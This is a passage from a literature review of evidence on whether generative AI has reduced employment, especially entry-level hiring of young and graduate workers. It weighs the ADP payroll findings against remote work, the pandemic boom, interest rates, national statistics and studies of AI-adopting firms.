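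The within-firm result has since become less certain. After improving how they match job titles to occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the August 2025 method now gives a decline of only about 5 percent in the most exposed group, which is less than half the original estimate and no longer statistically significant. The decline in the second most exposed group, which includes lawyers and financial analysts, is about 12 percent and still significant. If AI exposure were driving the change in a simple way, the most exposed group should have the larger decline.

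### Unemployment claims, LinkedIn profiles and syllabi

Frank and Javadian Sabet examined three other kinds of data and also concluded that the trouble began before ChatGPT. They first used state unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others, but this advantage began to narrow in early 2022. Their risk levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of rising faster.

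They also tested whether interest rates could account for the change. Without interest rates in the model, exposed occupations appeared to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. Once the model allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the additional effect after the release was close to zero. This is a reason for caution about treating November 2022 as the start of AI's effect. It doesn't settle the cause, though, because rates stayed high for most of the period after the release, which leaves little information for separating their effect from AI's.

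Unemployment claims also mostly leave out young people who aren't being hired, because someone who has never had a job usually can't claim. The ADP study finds less hiring and no increase in departures, so one would expect claims to stay level even if AI were reducing entry-level hiring.

Frank and Javadian Sabet used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to compare each graduating class's share of highly exposed new jobs with its share of all new jobs. For example, if the class of 2022 started 20 percent of all new jobs in a month but only 18 percent of the most exposed ones, its gap would be (18 − 20)/20, or −10 percent. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than those of 2013 to 2020, and the shortfall started months before ChatGPT's release. The 2021 and 2022 classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, so the problem wasn't specific to work that AI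 can do.

When Frank and Javadian Sabet followed every graduating class for the same 12 months, 2023 graduates who went into exposed jobs still found work faster than their peers. An apparent increase in how long graduates took to find exposed jobs was misleading because researchers had less time to observe the most recent classes.

Their third source was 3 million university syllabi, which they used to estimate how much of a graduate's education covered tasks that language models can do. Graduates whose courses covered more of these tasks had slightly shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release, whereas they should have struggled most if AI had made their education worthless. However, the newest syllabi were from 2017, and students choose their courses, so the more able or ambitious ones may have chosen more exposed subjects.

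The salary premium for graduates entering a more exposed occupation, however, shrank by about 70 percent after ChatGPT's release. A data company estimated these salaries from job titles and other details. The ADP records, which contain actual base pay, show no such pattern among young new hires.

The disagreement with the ADP study may be partly due to the different periods covered. The unemployment data end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024, while the ADP gap continued to grow until June 2026. Other forces could have caused an early slump, and AI could have had an effect later.

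### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer remote work as an explanation for the age difference. Junior workers need supervision and learn by being near experienced colleagues. Remote work makes both harder, so firms whose staff work from home have less reason to hire beginners, while experienced workers are less affected.

The effects of remote work are difficult to separate from those of AI because the two affect nearly the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by AI exposure and by how often employers offered remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

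Lambert and Schindler use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, remote work and AI exposure each predict a similar decline in the junior share of new hires, around 5 percentage points by 2025 for a two-standard-deviation increase. In an analysis that included both, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

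They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hiring more than other firms with a similar mix of occupations. This is better evidence than a comparison of occupations, although firms that offered remote work may have differed in other ways. The paper has no equivalent test for AI because comparable data on firms' use of AI don't exist.

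Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on the ADP data and got the opposite result. With AI exposure and remote work both included, the junior share of hiring fell 1.5 percentage points more between 2019 and 2025 for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure. Remote work was associated with a slightly higher share. But AI exposure was already associated with a 0.6-point fall in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so AI can hardly explain the full 1.5 points.

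The studies' data differ in ways that could affect their results. Lambert and Schindler take hires from online résumés, mostly on LinkedIn, and define junior by the level of the position, while the ADP study defines it by age. A 24-year-old hired as a "senior analyst" would count as junior only in the ADP study. The definition also seems to affect findings on job postings. Iscenko and Curto Millet inferred seniority from job titles and descriptions, and found no extra fall in junior postings within exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler used postings from the same supplier but counted as junior those asking for three years' experience or less, and found that the junior share fell more in exposed occupations than in others.

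Remote work can't be the whole explanation, because the ADP gap also appears in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work and AI may also have acted together. The economist David Deming suggests in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate pieces of routine work that machines could read. A task that a manager already sends by message and gets back as a file is easier to give to an AI system.

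The difference affects how long the damage lasts. Firms could learn to train juniors remotely or bring them into the office more often, but neither would help much if AI had taken over the work.

### The pandemic boom

Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, had risen about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen about 30 points. Measuring the decline from the peak would greatly exaggerate any effect of AI.

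Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide the fall into two parts. The first 13 points reversed the boom, returning the most exposed occupations to about their earlier relative level by November 2022. The other 17 points took them below that level. If the pandemic were the only cause, the decline should have stopped at the earlier level, but it continued for more than three years.

This is a good argument against the view that employment simply returned to normal, but two pre-pandemic years are a short baseline. Employment can also fall below normal after a hiring boom, because a company that hired too many juniors in 2021 may need fewer than usual for several years, particularly if few people leave. That could explain a delayed recovery, but it becomes less convincing each year the gap keeps growing.

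The pandemic-era boom in technology hiring doesn't explain the result either. Leaving out computer occupations reduces the estimate from 19.3 to 19.0 points, and leaving out technology firms reduces it to 16.6. These results count against another possible cause that Frank and Javadian Sabet mention, a 2022 US tax change that made software development more expensive.

### A much smaller gap in the national survey

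Since ADP's clients aren't a random sample of employers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. In the survey, young workers' employment between 2022 and 2024 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, compared with a gap of 13.2 points in the ADP data. The confidence interval for the survey estimate includes zero.

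The two sources agree in some industries but not others. These are the gaps, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed occupations.

| Sector | National survey | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |

The ADP result holds up in industries that employ many highly educated people. Nationally, growth in exposed jobs in sectors such as health and education seems to have offset much of the decline. A young accountant who would once have joined a bank may now work for a hospital. ADP's sample has relatively few young workers in these growing sectors, and researchers can't use it to track people who take jobs at firms outside the sample.

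Some of the discrepancy may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weight it gives to different respondents. Counting respondents without weights increases the national gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. The monthly Current Population Survey is too small to help much, with only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month.

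Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that government administrative data show a consistent pattern by age and industry. They also warn against applying the size of the ADP gap to the whole economy. The gap is 19 percent among young workers at these firms, but it could be much smaller nationally.

### Education: another cause, or how AI has its effect?

In the firms with records since 2018, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations falls from 18 points to 9 after accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation. This is the most important result for highly educated workers. It means that about half of the gap is also a difference between occupations with many graduates and those with few.

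In this invented example, 80 percent of young workers in exposed occupations are in fields where most people have a degree, compared with 20 percent of those in unexposed occupations. Employment changes as follows.

| | Few graduates | Many graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Unexposed occupations | +10% | −5% |
| Exposed occupations | 0% | −10% |

On average, unexposed occupations grow by 7 percent (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5) and exposed ones shrink by 8 percent, a gap of 15 percentage points. But the gap is 10 points among occupations with few graduates and 5 among those with many, so it averages 7.5 points between occupations with similar shares of graduates. The other 7.5 points arise because occupations with many graduates do worse at every level of exposure.

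The real data follow a similar pattern. In occupations where over 70 percent of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made relatively little difference. In occupations where under 30 percent have a degree, young workers' employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. This gap between the least and most exposed extended to workers as old as 30, so experience may protect people without degrees less well.

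The ADP study is thus better evidence that AI is affecting customer service representatives and office clerks than that it is affecting lawyers or financial analysts. Young people in graduate occupations have clearly lost ground at these firms, but how much of an occupation's work AI can do only weakly predicts which of those occupations they lost ground in.

One interpretation is that education is a confounder, meaning that it is related to AI exposure but also has its own effect on jobs. Students who studied partly in lockdown may have learned less, or employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, the smaller estimate of 9 points is closer to the truth, and even that could include the effects of other causes. Frank and Javadian Sabet favour this interpretation because their own data suggest a weak market for new graduates in general.

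The other interpretation is that AI reduces demand for graduates because it is good at the codified knowledge that universities teach. If so, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure, and the 18-point estimate would be more informative.

Comparing graduate occupations only with each other could also understate AI's effect. Exposure scores can easily distinguish an accountant from a plumber, but they are much less reliable for ranking an accountant against a lawyer, and errors in these finer distinctions tend to make a real effect look smaller. AI may also have reduced entry-level hiring by a similar amount across most graduate occupations, which this comparison would miss.

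Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range. Deciding between them would require data on which employers use AI and for which tasks. The ADP records can't provide this because the firms in them are anonymous.

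## National statistics: employment and unemployment across white-collar work

National statistics cover employers outside the ADP payroll sample, so they can help show whether AI has reduced employment or only moved it. Unemployment hasn't clearly risen faster among exposed workers than among others, but there are fewer white-collar jobs than in 2023, and fewer young people are starting work in exposed industries.

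### Changes in the mix of occupations

If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the share of employment in occupations exposed to it would shrink. The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, tracks the mix of occupations with a dissimilarity index. The index adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. Here is an invented economy with three occupations.

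| Occupation | Share of jobs in 2022 | Share of jobs in 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 20% | 17% | −3 |
| Nurses | 30% | 32% | +2 |
| Drivers | 50% | 51% | +1 |

The changes add up to 6 points, so the index is 3, which means 3 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the 2022 mix.

The real index uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes the lab's first results, from October 2025. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had after the introduction of computers and the internet, but the change had sped up before the release. The shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed about the same.

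The lab's October 14, 2026 update had similar results, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear change in the mix of occupations in step with AI's arrival.

The Yale researchers say their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one. Suppose exposed occupations have 40 percent of all jobs, and 8 percent of the people in them are aged 22 to 25. If employment of this young group fell by 19 percent, as in the ADP comparison, and all of the missing workers found jobs in other occupations, the index would rise by only about 0.6 points. If firms instead replaced each missing young worker with an older one, the index wouldn't rise at all.

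The blogger Dave Friedman objects that such statistics can't show how AI changes the work itself. This is true, since an analyst who hands half the job to AI still counts as an analyst. But if employers then wanted far fewer analysts, the index would show it.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic looked at unemployment instead, because it measures harm more directly than job advertisements do. Advertisements for one occupation may fall without hurting anyone if a related occupation is hiring. The Current Population Survey asks unemployed people about their previous job, so the researchers could compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30 percent with none. The gap has changed little since ChatGPT's release, and the change is not statistically significant.

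The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would easily pick up what Massenkoff and McCrory call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3 to 6 percent. But the exposed group is a quarter of the workforce, or about 40 million people, so AI could have put 300,000 of them out of work without the test clearly showing it.

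Displaced workers might also retire or change occupation instead of becoming unemployed. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) looked for this in *AI and Jobs*, an early study for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and checked what workers were doing a year later. The most exposed workers were the least likely to have left the labour force, and the share leaving had been roughly flat since 2022. Workers in this group changed occupations no more often than before the pandemic, and fewer of them moved to less exposed occupations than had done so in 2018.

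Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. The difference has since nearly disappeared. When SIEPR repeated the calculation with data up to 2026, the increases since 2022 were 0.77 and 0.85 points. Unemployment has therefore risen by almost half a point among the most exposed workers since early 2025, and has barely changed among the least exposed. Exposed workers normally have lower unemployment, so a rise of 0.77 points is a larger proportional increase for them than it would be for the least exposed.

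The results also depend on how exposure is measured. The figures above use the index by Felten and colleagues, which rates abilities. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also used the Eloundou scores, which rate tasks, and found that unemployment had risen about 0.2 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), two Federal Reserve Board economists, found a clearer effect in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They combined exposure scores with a measure of adoption, the share of an industry's job postings that list AI skills. Unemployment rose more among workers who scored high on both than among other workers. Their risk of losing a job did not rise relative to other groups, but unemployed people took longer to find work. Moves directly from one job to another also became less common.

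From these changes, Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment (the rate when the economy is neither booming nor in recession) by about 0.2 percentage points, or around 340,000 people. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain, and hiring of the affected workers has recently shown signs of recovery. Their adoption measure also tends to pick out technology companies, which cut hiring after the pandemic for other reasons. Still, the other unemployment tests are too imprecise to rule out an effect of this size.

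### Why missing hires barely move the unemployment rate

Massenkoff and McCrory also tested hiring directly. The survey covers the same people in consecutive months, so it shows when someone starts a new job. Each month, about 2 percent of 22- to 25-year-olds started a job in an occupation with no observed exposure, and this rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which these young workers started exposed jobs was 14 percent lower than in 2022. This drop is barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 saw no similar drop.

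Yet Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat. One reason is that many people looking for their first job have no previous occupation to report, so they don't appear in the figures for exposed workers. The official definition of unemployment also requires a person to be out of work, available and actively looking, so it excludes graduates who stop looking for work and return to university, or who take a job in a shop.

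Suppose employers hire 200,000 fewer young people a year into jobs exposed to AI. Of those who miss out, 120,000 take other work, 30,000 stay in education, and 50,000 spend an extra six months looking for a job. This would add 25,000 unemployed people at any one time to a labour force of about 170 million, raising the unemployment rate by 0.015 percentage points. After three years, 600,000 people would have missed out on the jobs they wanted, but the change in the national rate would be too small to notice.

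Layoffs affect unemployment statistics more than a decline in entry-level hiring does, because nearly everyone who loses a job has a previous occupation to be counted under and most start looking for work immediately. A low unemployment rate is therefore much better evidence against mass layoffs than against such a decline.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

A more pessimistic estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation, and the non-profit RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives its main figures. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report argues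 that the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US has more than $500 million to help workers change careers. Its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The organisation therefore has an interest in drawing attention to displacement, though this is no reason to doubt the job counts.

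The report defines white-collar work narrowly. The broader official grouping includes roughly 100 million American workers, about three times as many. Other definitions can also give different results. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith 2026, Pew Research Center) found that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, a gap that came largely from workers without a bachelor's degree.

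The shortfall also depends heavily on the assumed trend, because a small difference in annual growth adds up over seven years. The table shows how many jobs would be missing if normal growth after 2019 had been slightly slower than the 2005–19 trend implies.

| Normal growth, relative to the 2005–19 path | Expected jobs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.2 points a year slower | 32.9 million | 1.0 million |
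| 0.4 points a year slower | 32.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 0.65 points a year slower | 31.9 million | None |

Such a slowdown is plausible even without AI, since the American population is ageing and more people retire each year. But the trend from 2005 to 2019 includes the deep recession of 2007–09, and a trend based only on the recovery that followed would probably be steeper, which would make the shortfall larger.

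The fall of 700,000 depends on the starting month, though not on any assumed trend. In April 2023, after the pandemic hiring boom, there were about 32.6 million of these jobs. If the 2005–19 trend is growth of 1 percent a year, it would have put employment at 32.3 million that month, about 300,000 below the actual level. In that case, the first part of the decline would have been a return to trend, but employment kept falling after that.

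A general economic slowdown is a poor explanation, given the 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere. The report mentions higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. It also found that, in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but virtually unchanged across the wider economy. This difference is consistent with an effect of AI, but remote work could also produce it.

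The Yale results are consistent with the fall in white-collar jobs. A loss of 700,000 of these jobs while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million would reduce their share of employment from about 20.5 to 19.6 percent. An index that combines every occupation can easily miss a change of less than one percentage point over three and a half years.

### Young workers' hiring in government records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses administrative records that link employers to their workers. The records cover far more employers than ADP's data but don't list occupations, so Tucker compares industries within each state by how exposed their work is to AI.

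In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by a statistically adjusted 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. In less exposed industries, it was stable. Most of the decline came from reduced hiring, and it appeared across most sectors. These findings make it less likely that the ADP result is peculiar to ADP's clients.

In Tucker's data, the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it recovered because the number of young workers had shrunk, which makes the recovery less encouraging. If an industry has 100 young workers and hires 20 a quarter, its hiring rate is 20 percent. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 17.6 a quarter, the rate is still 20 percent, although it hires fewer people.

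Tucker also finds that industries with high AI exposure were not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates, and that such changes could explain at most a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment up to mid-2025. This weakens the case made by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who argue that interest rates caused the decline and that exposed industries are especially sensitive to them.

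It is harder to explain why hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around AI. Employers may have left posts empty because they expected AI to do the work soon, or the release may have coincided with the slump in technology hiring. Comparing young workers with older ones in the same industries, Tucker also found some evidence that trends had begun to change around the start of the pandemic. But even in this stricter comparison, hiring to replace departing young workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out.

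### Layoffs of graduates in California

Tucker's records show a decline in hiring, but some experienced graduates have also lost their jobs. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, linked unemployment benefit claims to the exposure scores of claimants' previous occupations. The claims data include education, so the researchers could look at graduates separately.

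Across California, they found no surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. The most exposed occupations' share of claims rose from 27.8 percent in 2017–19 to 30.3 percent in 2023–25, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among people with a bachelor's degree, however, monthly claims from the most exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to over 22,000 in July 2023, and were still at about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in the least exposed occupations rose less.

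The peak in July 2023 came too early to be mainly an effect of AI. Technology companies were then reversing their pandemic hiring, and claims normally rise in the middle of the year. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the average AI exposure of people claiming benefits had also started rising several months before ChatGPT's release. The later figures are harder to explain this way, because layoffs from an overhiring correction should have ended by 2026. Hyman and colleagues regard these later figures as an early sign of possible AI-related disruption, but not proof.

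To check whether AI-related layoffs would show up in claims data, the researchers looked at six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Claims from their former workers jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58 percent of those laid off filed within ten weeks. The data therefore capture mass layoffs reasonably well, whatever their real cause. Like other claims data, they mostly miss young people looking for a first job.

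More recent data show no acceleration. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports about 49,800 unemployment claims from the occupations most exposed to AI in October 2026, down slightly from 50,500 the month before. These figures cover workers at all levels of education, so they could hide a rise among graduates.

### Recent graduates

Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, compared with 4.2 percent for all workers (Zahn, 2026, *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*). Four years earlier, the two rates had been almost the same. Recent graduates' position has worsened relative to the overall workforce, but these figures alone don't show why.

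If AI were causing recent graduates' unemployment, the problem should have become worse as more firms adopted AI. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. The official rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so they also checked a broader rate that counts everyone who said they wanted a job. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher for recent graduates, but it hadn't risen significantly either.

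They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where people can work remotely. The New York Fed went further in a June 2026 post quoted by the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, estimating that remote work can explain 64 percent of the increase in young graduates' unemployment.

Graduates also have not moved in large numbers into jobs that don't require a degree. The Economic Policy Institute notes that the share of graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly over three years and remains below its 2017 level.

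These averages combine computer science graduates with nurses and teachers. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) separates these groups by scoring each university subject according to the occupations its graduates used to enter. It then links graduation records to later earnings records, which show what graduates earn even if they take jobs unrelated to their subject.

*Graduating into Disruption* reports that, after ChatGPT's release, the share of graduates in the most exposed subjects with any recorded job soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points, and their initial earnings fell by 13 percent. Employment also fell in some other exposed subjects, but by less. If the most exposed subjects account for a tenth of graduates, a 5-point fall among them lowers employment among all new graduates by only half a point, which a general survey of graduates could easily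 miss.

Graduates' earnings fell partly because some took jobs in shops, restaurants and hotels instead of in technology and professional services. This can explain why starting pay stayed flat in the ADP records. Suppose 100 graduates would all have earned $80,000 in exposed jobs, but ten of them now work in shops for $40,000. The group's average earnings fall by 5 percent. ADP's figures for the exposed jobs would show no decline, because pay in those jobs hasn't changed and the figures exclude the ten shop workers.

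The study can't separate the effects of AI from those of the slump in technology hiring, which affected many of the same graduates. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) notes that earnings in the most exposed subjects had already weakened before ChatGPT's release, though they fell substantially further afterwards. Hill, an education technology analyst, concludes that AI is increasingly likely to be making things worse for new graduates, but that nobody knows how much of the damage it has caused.

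### Pay among all exposed workers

Employers who want fewer workers might also raise pay more slowly. Before language models, pay rose faster in occupations with high AI exposure than in others, and workers in those occupations tended to work longer hours. Ahn and Carollo found that both differences shrank markedly afterwards. In Tucker's records, earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries slowed only slightly relative to other industries.

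*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports a 6.7 percent relative decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The commoditisation model predicts this pattern, but the decline was 24.3 percent among service workers and 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners had no significant decline.

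It is hard to believe that AI caused a fall of 24 percent. Low-paid workers in restaurants and shops received unusually large raises after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, and comparing exposed workers with them could make the exposed workers' pay look weak. The paper offers no evidence that AI has so far reduced pay for highly paid professionals.

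## Employer records and surveys: what happens in firms that adopt AI

National statistics on occupations and industries don't show which employers use AI. If AI is reducing the hiring of young workers, the reduction should be largest at firms that have adopted it. Researchers have tested this in several countries, with conflicting results. In Denmark, employers that encourage staff to use AI chatbots have not cut young workers' jobs more than other employers. In the US, firms that recruit specialists to build AI into their work have since hired fewer juniors, while firms that spend heavily on AI tools have expanded their entry-level staff.

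### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, legal professionals, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 people, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces replied in late 2024. They linked the replies to monthly government records of earnings, hours and occupation, which let them follow the same people from before ChatGPT's release until December 2024.

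About 43 percent of employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, and only 6 percent banned them. Among workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent had used one at work. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and provided training, 93 percent had used one, and 19 percent said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

Chatbot adoption had no measurable effect on pay or hours. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. The change in this gap since then was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also didn't change relative to other workplaces.

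Young workers' jobs have declined in several of these occupations in Denmark, as in the US. Early-career workers' share of employment was about 8 percent and fell by 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard found no larger decline at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at other workplaces, and could rule out a difference of more than 0.33 points. Since 43 percent of workplaces encourage chatbot use, adoption at these workplaces explains at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or about a quarter of the decline.

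Eighty-five percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks were new. Teachers had to detect AI-written homework, for example, and legal professionals wrote rules for using AI. About 8 percent of users had taken on new tasks where employers did not promote chatbots, compared with 17 percent where they did. This fits the task model, in which new tasks can make up for automated ones.

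In Denmark, chatbot users became more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, or people in new jobs may find chatbots more useful. This pattern did not appear among teachers and accountants, whose occupations require years of formal training.

The study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when workplace AI mostly meant a chatbot that answered questions. It can't show how employers respond to agents that complete a day's work by themselves.

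### American firms that recruit AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used a much narrower definition of adoption. They searched almost 200 million US job postings for "integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into a firm's work, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one by March 2025. Only 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so, but they accounted for 16 percent of employment in the data. The researchers used LinkedIn profiles to track how many junior and senior staff each firm had between 2015 and early 2025.

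Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022, then fell at adopters by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. The drop was also about 9 percent when the researchers compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, so a general hiring freeze at adopters can't explain it.

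The decline was concentrated in the junior jobs most exposed to AI. Adopters also became somewhat less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones. There was no sign that juniors were taking over senior work instead. The decline was larger for graduates of mid-ranked universities than for graduates of the most or least prestigious ones.

Most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than the comparison implied, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in junior hiring at about 80 percent, relative to an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter. But that average appears to cover all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. The average adopter hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop was probably closer to 25 percent.

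The smaller figure also fits the fall in employment. With 4.0 fewer hires and 1.1 fewer departures a quarter, a firm has about 17 fewer juniors after six quarters. This is 8 percent of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter, close to the estimated fall of 9 percent.

The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment started falling in the first quarter of 2023, when only about one in twenty of these firms had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, and because not hiring is cheaper than dismissing people later. But when they lined up firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement, junior employment was flat for the two years before that date and began to fall about six months after it. If firms had mainly been acting in advance, some of the fall should have come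 before the advertisement.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom is another possible cause, since 24 percent of adopters are in the information sector, compared with 6 percent of other firms. The result held when the researchers allowed for different trends in each sector, but the sectors are broad, and "information" includes film studios and newspapers as well as software companies. The researchers also found that adopters had not cut jobs more than other firms after earlier unexpected changes in interest rates, but that test stops in 2021, before the steep rate increases of 2022.

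### Letting staff use AI and building it into the work

The Danish and American results may differ because the two studies define adoption differently. A law firm that tells associates they may use a chatbot would count as an adopter in the Danish study, but it would count in the American one only if it advertised a job such as building a system to draft its contracts.

Using a US Census Bureau survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that employment tended to decline at firms that deployed AI in business functions such as marketing or invested in it operationally. After accounting for this, they found no such association with workers' use of AI for their own tasks. If deeper integration reduces hiring, the Danish result is weak evidence of what will happen as more firms go beyond chatbots. But firms already trying to cut costs may be quicker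 to integrate AI, so the association doesn't show that AI caused the declines.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that US firms that adopted AI posted fewer job advertisements after 2022, but a Federal Reserve study cited by SIEPR found no negative effect of AI adoption on firms' postings.

### Exposure spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few

AI can also affect occupations within the same firm differently. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), using résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They identified each firm's uses of AI from the résumés of employees who build AI systems, then matched those uses to the tasks in each occupation.

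The researchers measured an occupation's average exposure and how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks. Concentrated exposure should do less harm, because workers can spend more time on the tasks that AI doesn't affect.

The employment data fit this reasoning. An occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher, and rose by about 7.5 percent when its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both would therefore have lost about 7 percent of its share, so focus only partly offsets the loss of tasks. This is some of the best evidence that the focus mechanism in the O-ring model affects employment.

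Firms that adopt AI may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons, so the researchers used an instrument, meaning something that influences adoption but shouldn't affect employment in any other way. Their instrument was the number of AI specialists coming from the universities where a firm usually recruits. For example, if Boston University produces more AI graduates than Wharton, firms that have long recruited at Boston University can adopt AI more cheaply. The method fails if those universities also became better sources of other useful recruits.

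The net effects on employment were small. Within firms, employment in occupations near the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the lowest-paid occupations. But firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed many highly paid people, so those occupations' share of total employment rose slightly. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years. AI did hardly any of food preparation workers' tasks, but their share also fell because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

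Almost all of this happened before generative AI. Earlier systems usually did one narrow job, such as detecting fraud, whereas a language model can help with most of an analyst's tasks. Its effects may therefore be closer to those of exposure spread over many tasks, which leaves workers few unaffected tasks to move to.

### Firms that became more productive or grew

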